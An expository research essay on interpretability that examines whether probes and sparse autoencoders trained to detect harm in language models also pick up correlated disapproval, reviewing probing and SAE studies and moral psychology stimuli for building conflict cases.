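In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how well a probe can detect an object from features correlated with it. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, on the activations of an image network. For each object, they then trained a second probe whose positive examples were pictures the first had wrongly classified as containing the object, so the second horse probe was trained without any pictures of horses. On held-out pictures, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two probes for an object was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets. A "harm" probe whose only positive examples were harmless but scandalous acts could presumably do well in the same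 way.

### Mixing without any gain in accuracy

Disapproval can leak into a harm probe even when harm alone is enough for perfect accuracy, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Their Lemma 3.1 concerns maximum-margin probes, which separate two classes without error using the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if it runs long enough on separable data. A few hundred examples in a space of several thousand dimensions are nearly always separable. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, for example, could separate the training examples perfectly for all 148 of their objects.

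The lemma assumes conditions that favour the probe: harm and disapproval occupy separate coordinates, and harm's coordinates alone classify every passage correctly. Among probes that use only harm, the one with the largest margin has certain passages closest to its boundary. If disapproval alone can sort those passages correctly into harmful and harmless, then the maximum-margin probe over both properties gives disapproval some weight. The proof tilts the harm-only probe slightly towards disapproval. This moves the closest passages further from the boundary, and the other passages were already far enough away that a small tilt doesn't bring them too close, so the tilted probe has a larger margin.

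Suppose harm comes in degrees. The mildest harmful passage is at 0.8 along u and the worst harmless one is at 0.2. Both are ordinary cases, so the holder disapproves of only the first. The conflict cases have harm values of 1 and 0. A probe along u has a margin of 0.30, while one along u + 0.2v has a margin of 0.39, which is the maximum. If the borderline passages were at 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the maximum-margin direction would be u + 0.45v. The closer the borderline passages are to each other in harm, the more of v the maximum-margin probe includes, although all of these probes are 100% accurate.

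The researcher can correct this by adding a mild harm that nobody minds, at 0.8 along u, and a disapproved-of act at 0.2. By the same arithmetic, the maximum-margin probe then returns to u. Borderline conflict cases therefore help this kind of probe more than flagrant ones do.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a model whose hidden state has one coordinate for a person's profession and one for gender. A probe for gender also puts weight on the profession coordinate, which is a problem for erasure methods that rely on such a probe. The lemma proves only that this unwanted weight is not zero, and its size depends on the data.

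### Norms, harmful requests and an untrained network

Researchers have trained many probes on moral or harmful text, mostly without varying harm and disapproval separately. In one of the earlier studies, *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) examined BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They turned verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" and found the direction along which BERT's representations of these questions varied most. This "moral direction", as they called it, accounted for about 26% of the variation. Each action's position along it correlated strongly with the share of people who answered yes to the same question. The respondents were 29 students and a larger group recruited online.

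The natural interpretation is that the direction represents predicted disapproval, because it was compared with people's verdicts, and Schramowski and colleagues describe it as reflecting the norms of society. But a direction that tracked harm would have ranked many of the same actions in much the same order. They had picked verbs already known to score as clearly good, clearly bad or in between, and stealing and killing also leave someone worse off.

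In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each of 55 kinds of harmful request that a chatbot ought to refuse, including employment scams, weapons and racial hate. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts and ten safe ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Average test accuracy was 0.90, but it fell to 0.65 on new data, which used harmful requests from one benchmark and school mathematics problems as the safe class.

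At almost every layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the 55 probe vectors. All 55 probes were trained to distinguish some category of prompts from Alpaca prompts, so they could share a direction even if the model has no single concept of harmfulness. The words that the probes scored highest included "warned" and "terrorism", but also "say", "top", "Halifax" and "the". The categories include tax planning, which seems more like something a company's usage policy would restrict than a kind of injury. The shared direction could therefore represent harm to a victim, a developer's disapproval of the request, or just the difference in style between two collections of prompts. Pushing the model along it cut the success rate of one jailbreak method from 94% to 50%. This shows that the direction affects refusals, but not which of the three it represents, since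 any of them might affect refusals.

Maruyama and Pace found direct evidence of the stylistic shortcut by following harm directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B, whose intermediate versions are public. They computed the directions as differences in means between harmful prompts in seven categories from the BeaverTails dataset and harmless prompts from Alpaca. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. An earlier version of their write-up reports AUROCs of about 0.9 or more near initialization, when the network's weights are still random and it has learned nothing about harm.

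Vocabulary is the likely explanation, because even a random network gives different words different hidden states, so a linear probe can pick out words common in one dataset and rare in the other. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model reword the test prompts, AUROC near initialization fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories, though it stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy. They then used test sets from *False Sense of Security* (2025), in which each harmful request has a "cleaned" twin with the same structure and a harmless topic. On these sets, probes on the untrained network scored roughly 0.5 to 0.7, and scores mostly rose with training. When the cleaned twins were also paraphrased, so that their style differed from the harmful requests, probes again scored high early in training.

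The fully trained model seems to represent something about harmful requests beyond their vocabulary. Comparing those requests with their harmless versions can't show what it is, because replacing a request for a bomb with a request for a cake removes both the danger to other people and the developer's objection.

### Moral foundations and ethical frameworks

Matching each text with a neutral partner from the start also removes much of the shortcut. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses 240 pairs, written with the help of a language model, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The moral sentences cover care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the six foundations of morality in a psychological theory called Moral Foundations Theory. On a version of OLMo-2 1B with random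 weights, probes trained on these pairs were right 51% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. On the fully trained model, accuracy reached 100% for every foundation at some layer, though on small test sets.

The six moral probes had an average pairwise cosine of 0.26 at a representative layer. Six non-moral probes, built the same way for properties such as tense, topic and sentiment, averaged 0.013, so the moral probes share something that not every set of probes shares. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted non-moral texts with a single shared pool of neutral statements, the average cosine rose to 0.53. This suggests that much of the apparent unity of the 55 harm probes may come from the Alpaca prompts they shared.

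If most of the moral sentences describe violations, disapproval is a good candidate for the shared component, since people condemn cheating, betrayal and desecration as well as cruelty. Harm might then distinguish the care probe from the others. But cheating and betrayal usually harm someone too, so the shared component could also be harm. A third candidate is emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson mentions a control for it, a set of emotional but non-moral sentences, but did not run it. The sentiment probe among the six non-moral probes can't replace that control, because there was no reason to expect the other five to share its emotional content.

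The angles should also be read with some caution, because they depend on the method and the texts used to find the directions. In the running example, the difference in means made two perpendicular concepts look almost identical, and the covariance correction would lower the cosine between the harm and disapproval probes from 0.99 to 0.87 at the higher noise level. At the first layer, Reblitz-Richardson likewise found a higher average cosine for differences in means (0.41) than for trained probes (0.22). When Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in a larger model from 30 vignettes written by psychologists, the cosine between the old and new care directions, both differences in means, was just 0.19. Five vignettes per foundation give a noisy estimate, but this evidence doesn't justify calling either direction the model's concept of care.

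In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) asked whether models reduce ethics to a single dimension of acceptability. They trained a separate probe on each of the five parts of ETHICS, a benchmark of moral scenarios that covers duties, consequences, character, justice and common sense, and tested each probe on the other parts. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe for duties was right 67% of the time on questions of character, while the probe for common sense was right 51% of the time on questions of justice. Xu and colleagues concluded that the model doesn't use one dimension for all five.

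The benchmark's parts on consequences and common sense offer the most useful comparison for separating harm from disapproval, because the first is closest to harm and the second is closest to what people would condemn. But the parts differ in format as well as subject, so a probe trained on one can fail on another for reasons unrelated to ethics. Xu and colleagues later found that their probes' predictions for a scenario correlated only weakly with those for a paraphrase of it. Steering along the probe directions changed whether the model preferred answer A or answer B without making its answers more ethical. Both results suggest that the probes had partly learned the benchmark's templates, and the study does not settle whether they tracked harm or disapproval.

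A study of 13 other models, *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, reports that several moral systems share a small "endorsement" subspace, in which each has its own direction. When researchers intervene on the model, one system's direction can partly substitute for another's. The name "endorsement" doesn't establish that the subspace represents approval, because an act can also be endorsed for sparing people harm.

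### Reading approval from hidden states

Researchers can also train a probe on approval instead of harm. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) used conversations in which a person had chosen between two chatbot replies. A separate model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, processed both replies, and a small network used its hidden states to predict which one the person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported 95.2% accuracy for this network and 84.5% for a linear probe. The third version, from November 2026, reports 64.7% and 61.5%.

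Kirin traced the inflated figures to two mistakes in the evaluation. The first version tested the network with the preferred reply always in first position, and the network had learned to favour that position. With the order reversed, its accuracy dropped from 94.9% to 19.2%. The 64.7% comes from averaging its scores over both orders. For the linear probe, the first version turned each pair of replies into two mirror-image examples and then split the examples randomly between training and testing, so a probe that had learned one example automatically got its mirror image right.

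The second version introduced an error in the opposite direction. It cut off the end of long conversations, the only place where the two replies differ, so about 8% of the test pairs became identical and counted as failures. The probe scored 56.5%. Keeping the end of each conversation raised the score for the same set of layers to 60.6%.

The corrected probe is still right 61.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for choosing the longer reply and 52.9% for a regression on length and the size of the hidden states. So the hidden states contain some information about human preference, at least in this family of models. But 61.5% isn't comparable to the near-perfect scores of many harm probes, because two replies to the same question are much more alike than a bomb recipe and an Alpaca prompt. Each label also records one person's choice, so even a model that predicted the typical rater perfectly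 would get some labels wrong.

This study also does not rule out that the probe detects harm rather than disapproval. The conversations come from a project to train a helpful and harmless assistant, and some raters presumably preferred a reply because it was less dangerous. A probe could detect that difference in danger without representing anyone's opinion of it.

### Control tasks and tests on conflict cases

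Control tasks are a well-known safeguard against misleading probe accuracy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed them because a probe might learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the hidden states. In a control task, each word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it appears. The language model cannot supply these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

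For parts of speech, a linear probe on a language model called ELMo scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a gap, called selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but criticises this one as unlike natural language. For example, the word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents selectivity as a check on probes.

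Random labels can't show that a harm probe has learned disapproval, because they are unrelated to both harm and disapproval. If the researcher labels the thousand passages at random, no probe can be expected to beat 50% on held-out passages. The pure disapproval direction gets 90.7% of the harm labels right, so it would have a selectivity of about 41 points as a probe for harm. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) points out that memorisation is less of a concern for differences in means applied to new data, and adds a comparison with random directions. That comparison has a similar limit, because the disapproval direction would easily beat a random one.

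The researcher has to test the probe on conflict cases to expose the substitution. Disapproval is present in these cases exactly when harm is absent, so a probe that is right about harm 55% of the time matches the disapproval labels 45% of the time. Harm accuracy near 100% points to a harm probe, and accuracy near 0% points to a disapproval probe. Accuracy near 50% might mean an even blend or a useless probe, and accuracy on the ordinary passages distinguishes the two. All versions of a story should go in the same set, either training or test, or the leak that inflated the score of Kirin's linear probe will recur.

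*The Geometry of Truth* includes a good example of such a test, using probes trained on text labelled only as likely or unlikely. These probes identified true statements well in a set of Spanish–English translations, where likelihood and truth correlated at 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where the likelier statements tended to be false. Training on statements together with their opposites, such as "larger than" with "smaller than", made truth probes more accurate on new datasets, presumably because other features no longer correlated consistently with truth. The paper acknowledges that it can't separate truth from "commonly believed", since all its statements were uncontroversial. That distinction closely resembles the one between harm and disapproval.

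The same study shows why steering can't replace conflict cases. Steering Llama-2-13B with the difference in means from the likely-text data moved its verdicts on false statements 70% of the way to its usual verdicts on true ones, compared with 77% for the direction for truth about cities. The experiment used the translation statements, in which truth and likelihood nearly always agree. Similarly, a direction for disapproval might change a model's refusals as effectively as a direction for harm would if every test request were both harmful and condemned.

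Linear probes can isolate concepts when they vary separately. Mueller and colleagues trained probes for voice, tense, sentiment and topic on the middle layers of two small models. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own concept and no better than chance on the others. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) applies matched controls to the harder case of moral judgement.

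The number of conflict cases limits how much a test can show. With 50 cases, a score of 55% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the researcher can't tell whether the probe leans towards harm or towards disapproval. With 250, the margin is about 6 points, which still doesn't rule out an even blend. Getting the margin below 5 points takes nearly 400 cases. A poor score may also reflect the probe's training data rather than the model. In the running example, retraining the 55% probe on equal numbers of all four kinds of passage would raise its score on conflict cases to 95%.

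## How sparse autoencoders treat features that occur together

A sparse autoencoder uses no labels, so it avoids the errors that correlated labels can cause in a probe. But harm and disapproval also occur together in the hidden states it is trained on, and its training objective often rewards combining them in one feature.

### What the loss rewards

An SAE approximates each hidden state as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

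where b is a constant vector, the d's are dictionary vectors of length one, and the f's are their activations, which can't be negative. The standard version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the L1 norm of the activations multiplied by a weight λ. Neither term measures whether the features correspond to concepts.

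Without the noise, a dictionary with room for only one feature reconstructs the thousand passages of the running example best when that feature is an equal mix of harm and disapproval. This mix, (u + v)/√2, leaves an average squared error of 0.025. A pure harm feature, along u, leaves 0.25 even with the best choice of b, because it can't represent changes in disapproval. The mixed feature has an activation of 1.41 on a condemned harm and 0.71 on both the nursery with lead paint and the jigsaw puzzle in the pew, so its activation doesn't distinguish the two kinds of conflict case.

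If the autoencoder has two features, setting them to u and v reconstructs every passage exactly. But with any penalty on total activation, tilting them towards each other lowers the loss, because it reduces the activation needed for the 475 condemned harms and makes reconstruction less accurate only for the 50 conflict cases. At λ = 0.01, each feature in the best pair tilts about 4 degrees towards the other.

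With three features, the SAE can keep u and v and add (u + v)/√2 for condemned harms. This reduces the total activation on a condemned harm from 2 to 1.41, and the average per passage from 1.00 to 0.72, with no loss of accuracy. The feature along u points in exactly the right direction, but it is active only on the 25 harmful passages that the holder doesn't disapprove of, so it misses 95% of the harmful passages.

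*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mentions an example from Demian Till in which an SAE learns a feature for red triangles in addition to those for red things and triangles. Such a joint feature lets the SAE activate one feature instead of two whenever the concepts occur together, even if they are uncorrelated. A limited dictionary has room for only some joint features, and these reduce total activation most for pairs that occur together most often. Harm and disapproval are probably such a pair in ordinary text.

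### Feature hedging

The one-feature case is an extreme form of what Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. An SAE with fewer features than its data has concepts can reduce its reconstruction error by putting parts of several correlated concepts into one feature. They showed this with a single-feature SAE and a toy model of two concepts, represented by perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second occurred with it.

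| Relation between the concepts | Second present when the first is | Second present when the first isn't | What the feature learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first concept only |
| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The first, plus some of the second if the penalty was low |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first, minus some of the second |

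In the positively correlated case, hedging occurred at a penalty weight of 0.001 but not at 0.1. A feature that includes some of the second concept is also active when that concept appears alone, and a high penalty on this extra activation outweighs the benefit of mixing the concepts. In the hierarchical case, the second concept never appears alone, so the penalty had no effect. A high penalty also wouldn't help in the running example, where disapproval without harm is rare. Even at a weight of 0.1, a feature that mixes harm and disapproval equally has a loss of about 0.09, compared with 0.30 for a pure harm feature.

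When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two features, it recovered both concepts despite the correlation, even at the low penalty. They concluded that hedging comes from having too few features. But the correlation was only about 0.13. Both concepts appeared in 5% of inputs and only one appeared in 27.5%, whereas harm and disapproval appear together in 47.5% of the thousand passages and separately in 5%. The pressure to tilt the two features towards each other is about fifty times stronger for harm and disapproval, so this result is only weak evidence that an SAE would separate them.

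Nobody knows the true concepts in a real language model, so Chanin and colleagues devised an indirect measure, the hedging degree. They take a trained SAE, make a copy with 64 extra features, and continue training both versions on the same text. If an old feature contained part of a concept that now has its own feature, that part should move out of the old one. For each old feature, they therefore measure how much of the difference between its two versions lies in the space spanned by the new features. They subtract the corresponding figure for 64 random directions, then average over all the old features. A result above zero indicates hedging.

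They applied this measure to the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 features. Hedging was far greater in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer and declined as the number of features grew, but it did not reach zero in any SAE. In a separate case study, they added one feature to an SAE with 8,192. The new feature responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old feature that lost the most of its direction responded to the HTML attribute used to link style sheets.

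The hedging degree is an average over thousands of features, so a low value doesn't show that the features for harm and disapproval are free of mixing. It also detects mixing only with whatever the 64 new features represent. Features can merge even when they aren't correlated. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), a study of SAEs for models that handle both images and text, proves that limited capacity can make an SAE represent two different concepts with one feature if their directions are close.

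### Feature absorption

A larger dictionary reduces hedging but encourages feature absorption, which arises when one concept implies another, as being New York implies being a US city. An SAE with a feature for New York can include the "US city" direction in that feature and leave its general feature for US cities inactive on New York, which reduces total activation. The general feature then has gaps that aren't apparent from its label. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes a feature for words starting with S that might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

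Every murder harms someone, so a sparse autoencoder could include the harm information in a "murder" feature and leave the general harm feature inactive on murders. Every condemned harm is also a harm, so the joint feature in the running example has the same effect across all condemned harms.

Hedging changes a feature's direction, while absorption mainly changes which inputs activate it. The reconstruction term can cause hedging whenever two concepts are correlated, but the sparsity penalty causes absorption only when one concept implies the other. A larger dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, so researchers can't avoid both by choosing the right size.

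Matryoshka SAEs are the best-known attempt to prevent absorption. The first few hundred features have to reconstruct the hidden state on their own, as do the first few thousand, and so on, so a gap in a general feature hurts reconstruction at the smaller sizes. But each small set is in effect a narrow SAE, which increases hedging. Chanin and colleagues reduced the weight of the smaller sets so that absorption and hedging would roughly cancel. This gave a nearly perfect dictionary when three specific concepts were equally common, but no single weight worked for all three when their frequencies differed. On Gemma-2-2B, an intermediate weighting did better than either extreme on several tests.

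### How many features may be active

Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features directly instead of using a sparsity penalty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that setting this limit too low also mixes correlated concepts, even when the dictionary has a feature for each one. Their toy data had five concepts, each present in 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. An SAE with an average of two active features recovered all five. When they reduced the average to 1.8 and one concept had a correlation of +0.4 with each of the other four, the features for those four each gained some of that concept's direction. When the correlation was −0.4, they gained some of the opposite direction.

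The sign of the mixing thus matches the sign of the correlation. If the same happens with moral text, a feature for harm would contain some disapproval and a negative amount of anything that seldom accompanies harm, perhaps celebration. A researcher who amplified the feature to strengthen a model's representation of harm would also add disapproval and subtract celebration.

In the running example, suppose an SAE has two features but can use only one per passage. If its features are u and v, it leaves out either the harm or the disapproval in every condemned harm, and its average error is 0.475. If its features are v and a direction within one degree of the equal mix, the average error falls to 0.012. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that when two perpendicular concepts sometimes occur together and an SAE can use only one feature at a time, the solution with the lowest error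 mixes them.

This undermines the common practice of choosing the SAE that reconstructs hidden states best with a given number of active features. In a larger toy model, 11 of 50 concepts were present on average. An SAE limited to five active features had a squared error of 2.73 with its mixed dictionary, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. Raising the limit later in training didn't fully repair an SAE that had started with too low a limit.

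In real models, researchers have to infer the right number of active features per token from indirect evidence. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, small sets of SAE features identified known concepts best when about 200 features were active per token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many public SAEs use fewer than 100, even for large models. A harm feature found in a public SAE is therefore probably somewhat mixed with other features.

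### Tests on gender and profession

Researchers have lacked separate labels for harm and disapproval on the scale these tests need, so the best evidence about correlated concepts comes from biographies labelled with gender and profession. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on the hidden states of Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses. Every professor in their training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

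To correct it without new labels, they found the 67 SAE features that most influenced its answers. For each one, they read the passages that activated it most and looked at which words it made the model more or less likely to predict. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession and set those to zero.

| Classifier | Correct on profession | Answers that match gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
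|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Then retrained on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The result is impressive because nobody could have told from the biased biographies alone whether the classifier should use gender or profession. Marks and colleagues point out that "overseer approval" and "desirable behavior" might be just as hard to tell apart in a chatbot's training data. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) later selected the features with a sparse linear classifier instead. This method achieved similar accuracy in three language models with fewer features and less computing time, and gender matches were again close to 50%.

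Gender and profession are probably easier to separate than harm and disapproval. The SAEs were trained on a large body of ordinary text, which includes many female professors and male nurses, so gender and profession were inseparable only in the classifier's training data. Harm and disapproval usually appear together in ordinary text too, so the SAE itself may have combined them. Gender is also marked by words such as "she" and "her", which make a gender feature easy to recognise.

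Karvonen and colleagues turned the procedure into an automatic test, spurious correlation removal. It removes the features that contribute most to a probe for the unwanted property, such as gender, and computes

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy).

A score of 1 means that removing the features helped as much as training on balanced data. However, the automatic test needs a probe for gender alone to choose the features. A probe trained on male professors and female nurses would pick up profession just as well, so the test requires balanced data, which the original method did not need.

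Karvonen and colleagues ran this test on seven SAE designs, using four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories whose reviews differed in sentiment. Matryoshka SAEs scored best on Gemma-2-2B, and most other designs did worse as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Matryoshka SAEs didn't show this advantage on the smaller Pythia-160M.

These rankings now look doubtful. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked the test on artificial hidden states built from 16,384 known concepts. When the test removed ten features, it ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. When it removed 50 or more, better SAEs tended to score lower. On Gemma-2-2B, some scores fell as training continued. For a widely used SAE with 65,000 features, removing ten closed 17% of the gap and removing 500 closed 35%. The test is too unreliable to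 settle whether gender is spread across a great many features, as these figures suggest, and Chanin recommends against using it.

### Comparisons with plain probes

Comparisons with ordinary probes give more consistent results, and SAEs usually do worse. Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between concepts in generated sentences and found that probes identified the concepts better than SAEs at every level up to 0.9, though the probes also got worse above 0.5. Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and it generally took about ten features to match the performance of the whole set.

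Correlation between concepts may not be the main reason steering with these features has side effects. For a standard SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the intended effect averaged 0.25 times the sum of the side effects at a correlation of 0.1, and 0.29 times at a correlation of 0.9. However, these averages cover all the concepts, so they could hide a change in the correlated pair.

The earlier work that Chanin reviews supports the same conclusion. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on SAE features did worse than logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were noisy, or the test data differed from the training data. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety-related task. For a researcher who already has labelled conflict cases, training a probe on them is therefore probably the better choice. SAEs are more useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts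 to label, as in the experiment by Marks and colleagues, where the researchers found the problem by reading the features.

Newer designs have not solved this problem. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combined eight SAEs in two ways and removed the 20 features most related to gender. Training each SAE on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct improved the spurious-correlation score, but pooling independently trained SAEs lowered it, possibly because the pool contained more than 20 similar gender features and some remained. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds concept labels to the training objective of an SAE for an image generator, so that pictures with different labels activate different features. This addresses the cause directly, but using it for harm would require labels from cases where harm and disapproval conflict,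 as training a probe does.

### What a label from top examples can establish

In the running example, four quite different features would produce nearly the same list of top passages.

| Feature | Condemned harm | Harm only (the nursery) | Disapproval only (the jigsaw) | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure harm, u | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pure disapproval, v | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal mix, the only feature | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
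| Joint feature, alongside u and v | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the equal mix and the joint feature, all of the top 20 passages describe condemned harms. For the pure harm feature, an average of 19 of the top 20 do, and there is a 36% chance that all 20 do. The same is true of the pure disapproval feature. If a harm feature contains even a little disapproval, passages about condemned harms rank above the others, and the nursery passage drops off the list. A reader could reasonably label any of these features "harm" or "condemnation".

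Automatic labelling has the same weakness. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model writes a description from passages that activate the feature, including the strongest. A model then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages will activate the feature, where ten are random and four are drawn from passages that do activate it. For the joint feature, "harm" and "condemnation" would each be right about 98% of the time, because only 2.5% of random passages would reveal the error in either description. The widely used Gemma SAE that Chanin tested had an average score of 84%, so an error this small would go unnoticed.

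A good description of a feature also doesn't show that the language model learned the concept. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights, and the features of these SAEs scored only slightly lower on automatic labelling than those from the trained model. Chanin cites a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched those of trained SAEs on this test.

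A feature's top-activating examples can show that it responds strongly to certain passages, which is often enough to make the feature useful. In ordinary text, a feature labelled "harm" may be a good detector of harm that people condemn. But the label can't show that the feature also responds to harm nobody condemns, stays inactive when people disapprove of something harmless, or affects whether the model refuses a request.

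Failing to find separate features for harm and disapproval is also weak evidence that the model doesn't separate them. Chanin cites a finding that only about 30% of features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start, so a missing feature might appear in another run. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can also split a concept that varies continuously across several features, each covering part of the range. Harm comes in degrees, so one feature might respond to bruises and another to deaths, with none for harm in general.

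The middle columns of the table distinguish the four features, so a "harm" feature needs the same test on conflict cases as a harm probe. Such cases are rare or absent among the top examples.

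## Building test items in which harm and disapproval vary separately

To find conflict cases, researchers can start with psychology, because psychologists have argued for decades about whether people condemn acts they consider harmless. Their experiments have produced many short stories, with ratings of how well each one works.

### Moral rules and conventions

Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist, distinguished moral violations from conventional ones. A girl who pushes a boy off a swing breaks a moral rule, because the push would hurt him anywhere. Wearing your own clothes to a school with a uniform breaks a convention, and would be fine at a school without one. To tell the two apart, researchers ask people whether an act would still be wrong in a place where everyone accepted it. According to *Representations of moral violations*, Turiel's theory holds that people consider moral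 violations more wrong than conventional ones, and wrong regardless of local culture or authority.

The boy without a uniform is a conflict case because the school disapproves but nobody is harmed. If even young children recognise such cases, as Turiel held, people's writing should contain traces of the distinction between harm and disapproval for a language model to learn.

Critics doubted that people everywhere use harm to separate moral rules from social conventions. Richard Shweder and colleagues found that people in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar treated many rules about food and clothing as universal moral obligations, including a rule that widows must not eat fish. Turiel and colleagues replied that people there believed fish would arouse a widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit. Given those beliefs, eating fish would harm someone, so the example couldn't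 show that people moralise acts they think are harmless.

### Offensive stories in three cities

To avoid this objection, Haidt, Koller and Dias asked each participant directly whether anyone was hurt (*Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, 1993). They interviewed 360 adults and children from richer and poorer groups in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. Five of the stories described acts meant to be offensive but harmless, all of them private because an offensive act in public can upset the people who see it.

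| Story | Only the actor might be hurt | Someone else might be hurt | Would be bothered to see it | Actor should be stopped or punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it | 8% | 12% | 40% | 34% |
| A son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave | 23% | 11% | 37% | 20% |
| A family eats its dog after a car has killed it | 23% | 10% | 72% | 45% |
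| A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret | 36% | 23% | 68% | 64% |
| A man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it | 37% | 8% | 79% | 64% |

The figures are for adults, who named a possible victim in 38% of cases. The victim was usually the actor, who might feel guilty or fall ill. Only 13% of cases involved anyone else. The kissing story is the weakest conflict case because most adults thought it might hurt someone.

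Richer and poorer groups did not differ significantly in how much harm they saw, but the poorer groups condemned the acts far more often. Students at the University of Pennsylvania wanted the actor stopped or punished in 19% of cases, compared with 63% for adults recruited outside a McDonald's in a poor neighbourhood nearby. For the dog story, the figures were 10% and 80%. In 70% of cases, poorer adults in Recife called the acts wrong even for a country where they were customary. That figure rose to 76% when Haidt and colleagues counted only cases in which the person had said that the act would bother them but that nobody was hurt.

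The study also compared two predictors of whether someone would call an act universally wrong: whether they said the act would bother them and whether they saw a victim. In the seven groups that condemned the most, the answer about being bothered matched the verdict in 70% of cases, and the answer about a victim matched it in only 56%. In the four most permissive groups, three of them made up of university students, seeing a victim was the better predictor, at 66% compared with 55%.

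The schoolboy's case was less extreme but just as useful, because it shows that disapproval can be quite strong even when an act is ordinary and harmless. Only 17% of adults thought it would be wrong for another country to do without the uniform, but 60% wanted the boy stopped or punished.

Each group had only 30 members, and the experiment mainly tested one kind of conflict case, disapproval without harm. It is still good evidence that changing the audience can greatly alter disapproval while the story stays the same.

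### Whether people see harm in whatever they condemn

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) argues that people never intuitively see an act as both harmless and wrong. On this theory, people condemn an act when they perceive someone intentionally damaging a vulnerable victim, and they disagree about morality because they perceive harm in different places. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a Society for Personality and Social Psychology essay from the same side of the debate, describes a Southern Baptist preacher who wrote to thank its authors. He said they had recognised that his congregation opposed gay marriage because it believed gay marriage was harmful. If the theory is right, a person who tells an interviewer that nobody was hurt may still sense a victim, and explicit answers like those in the Philadelphia and Brazil interviews can't rule this out.

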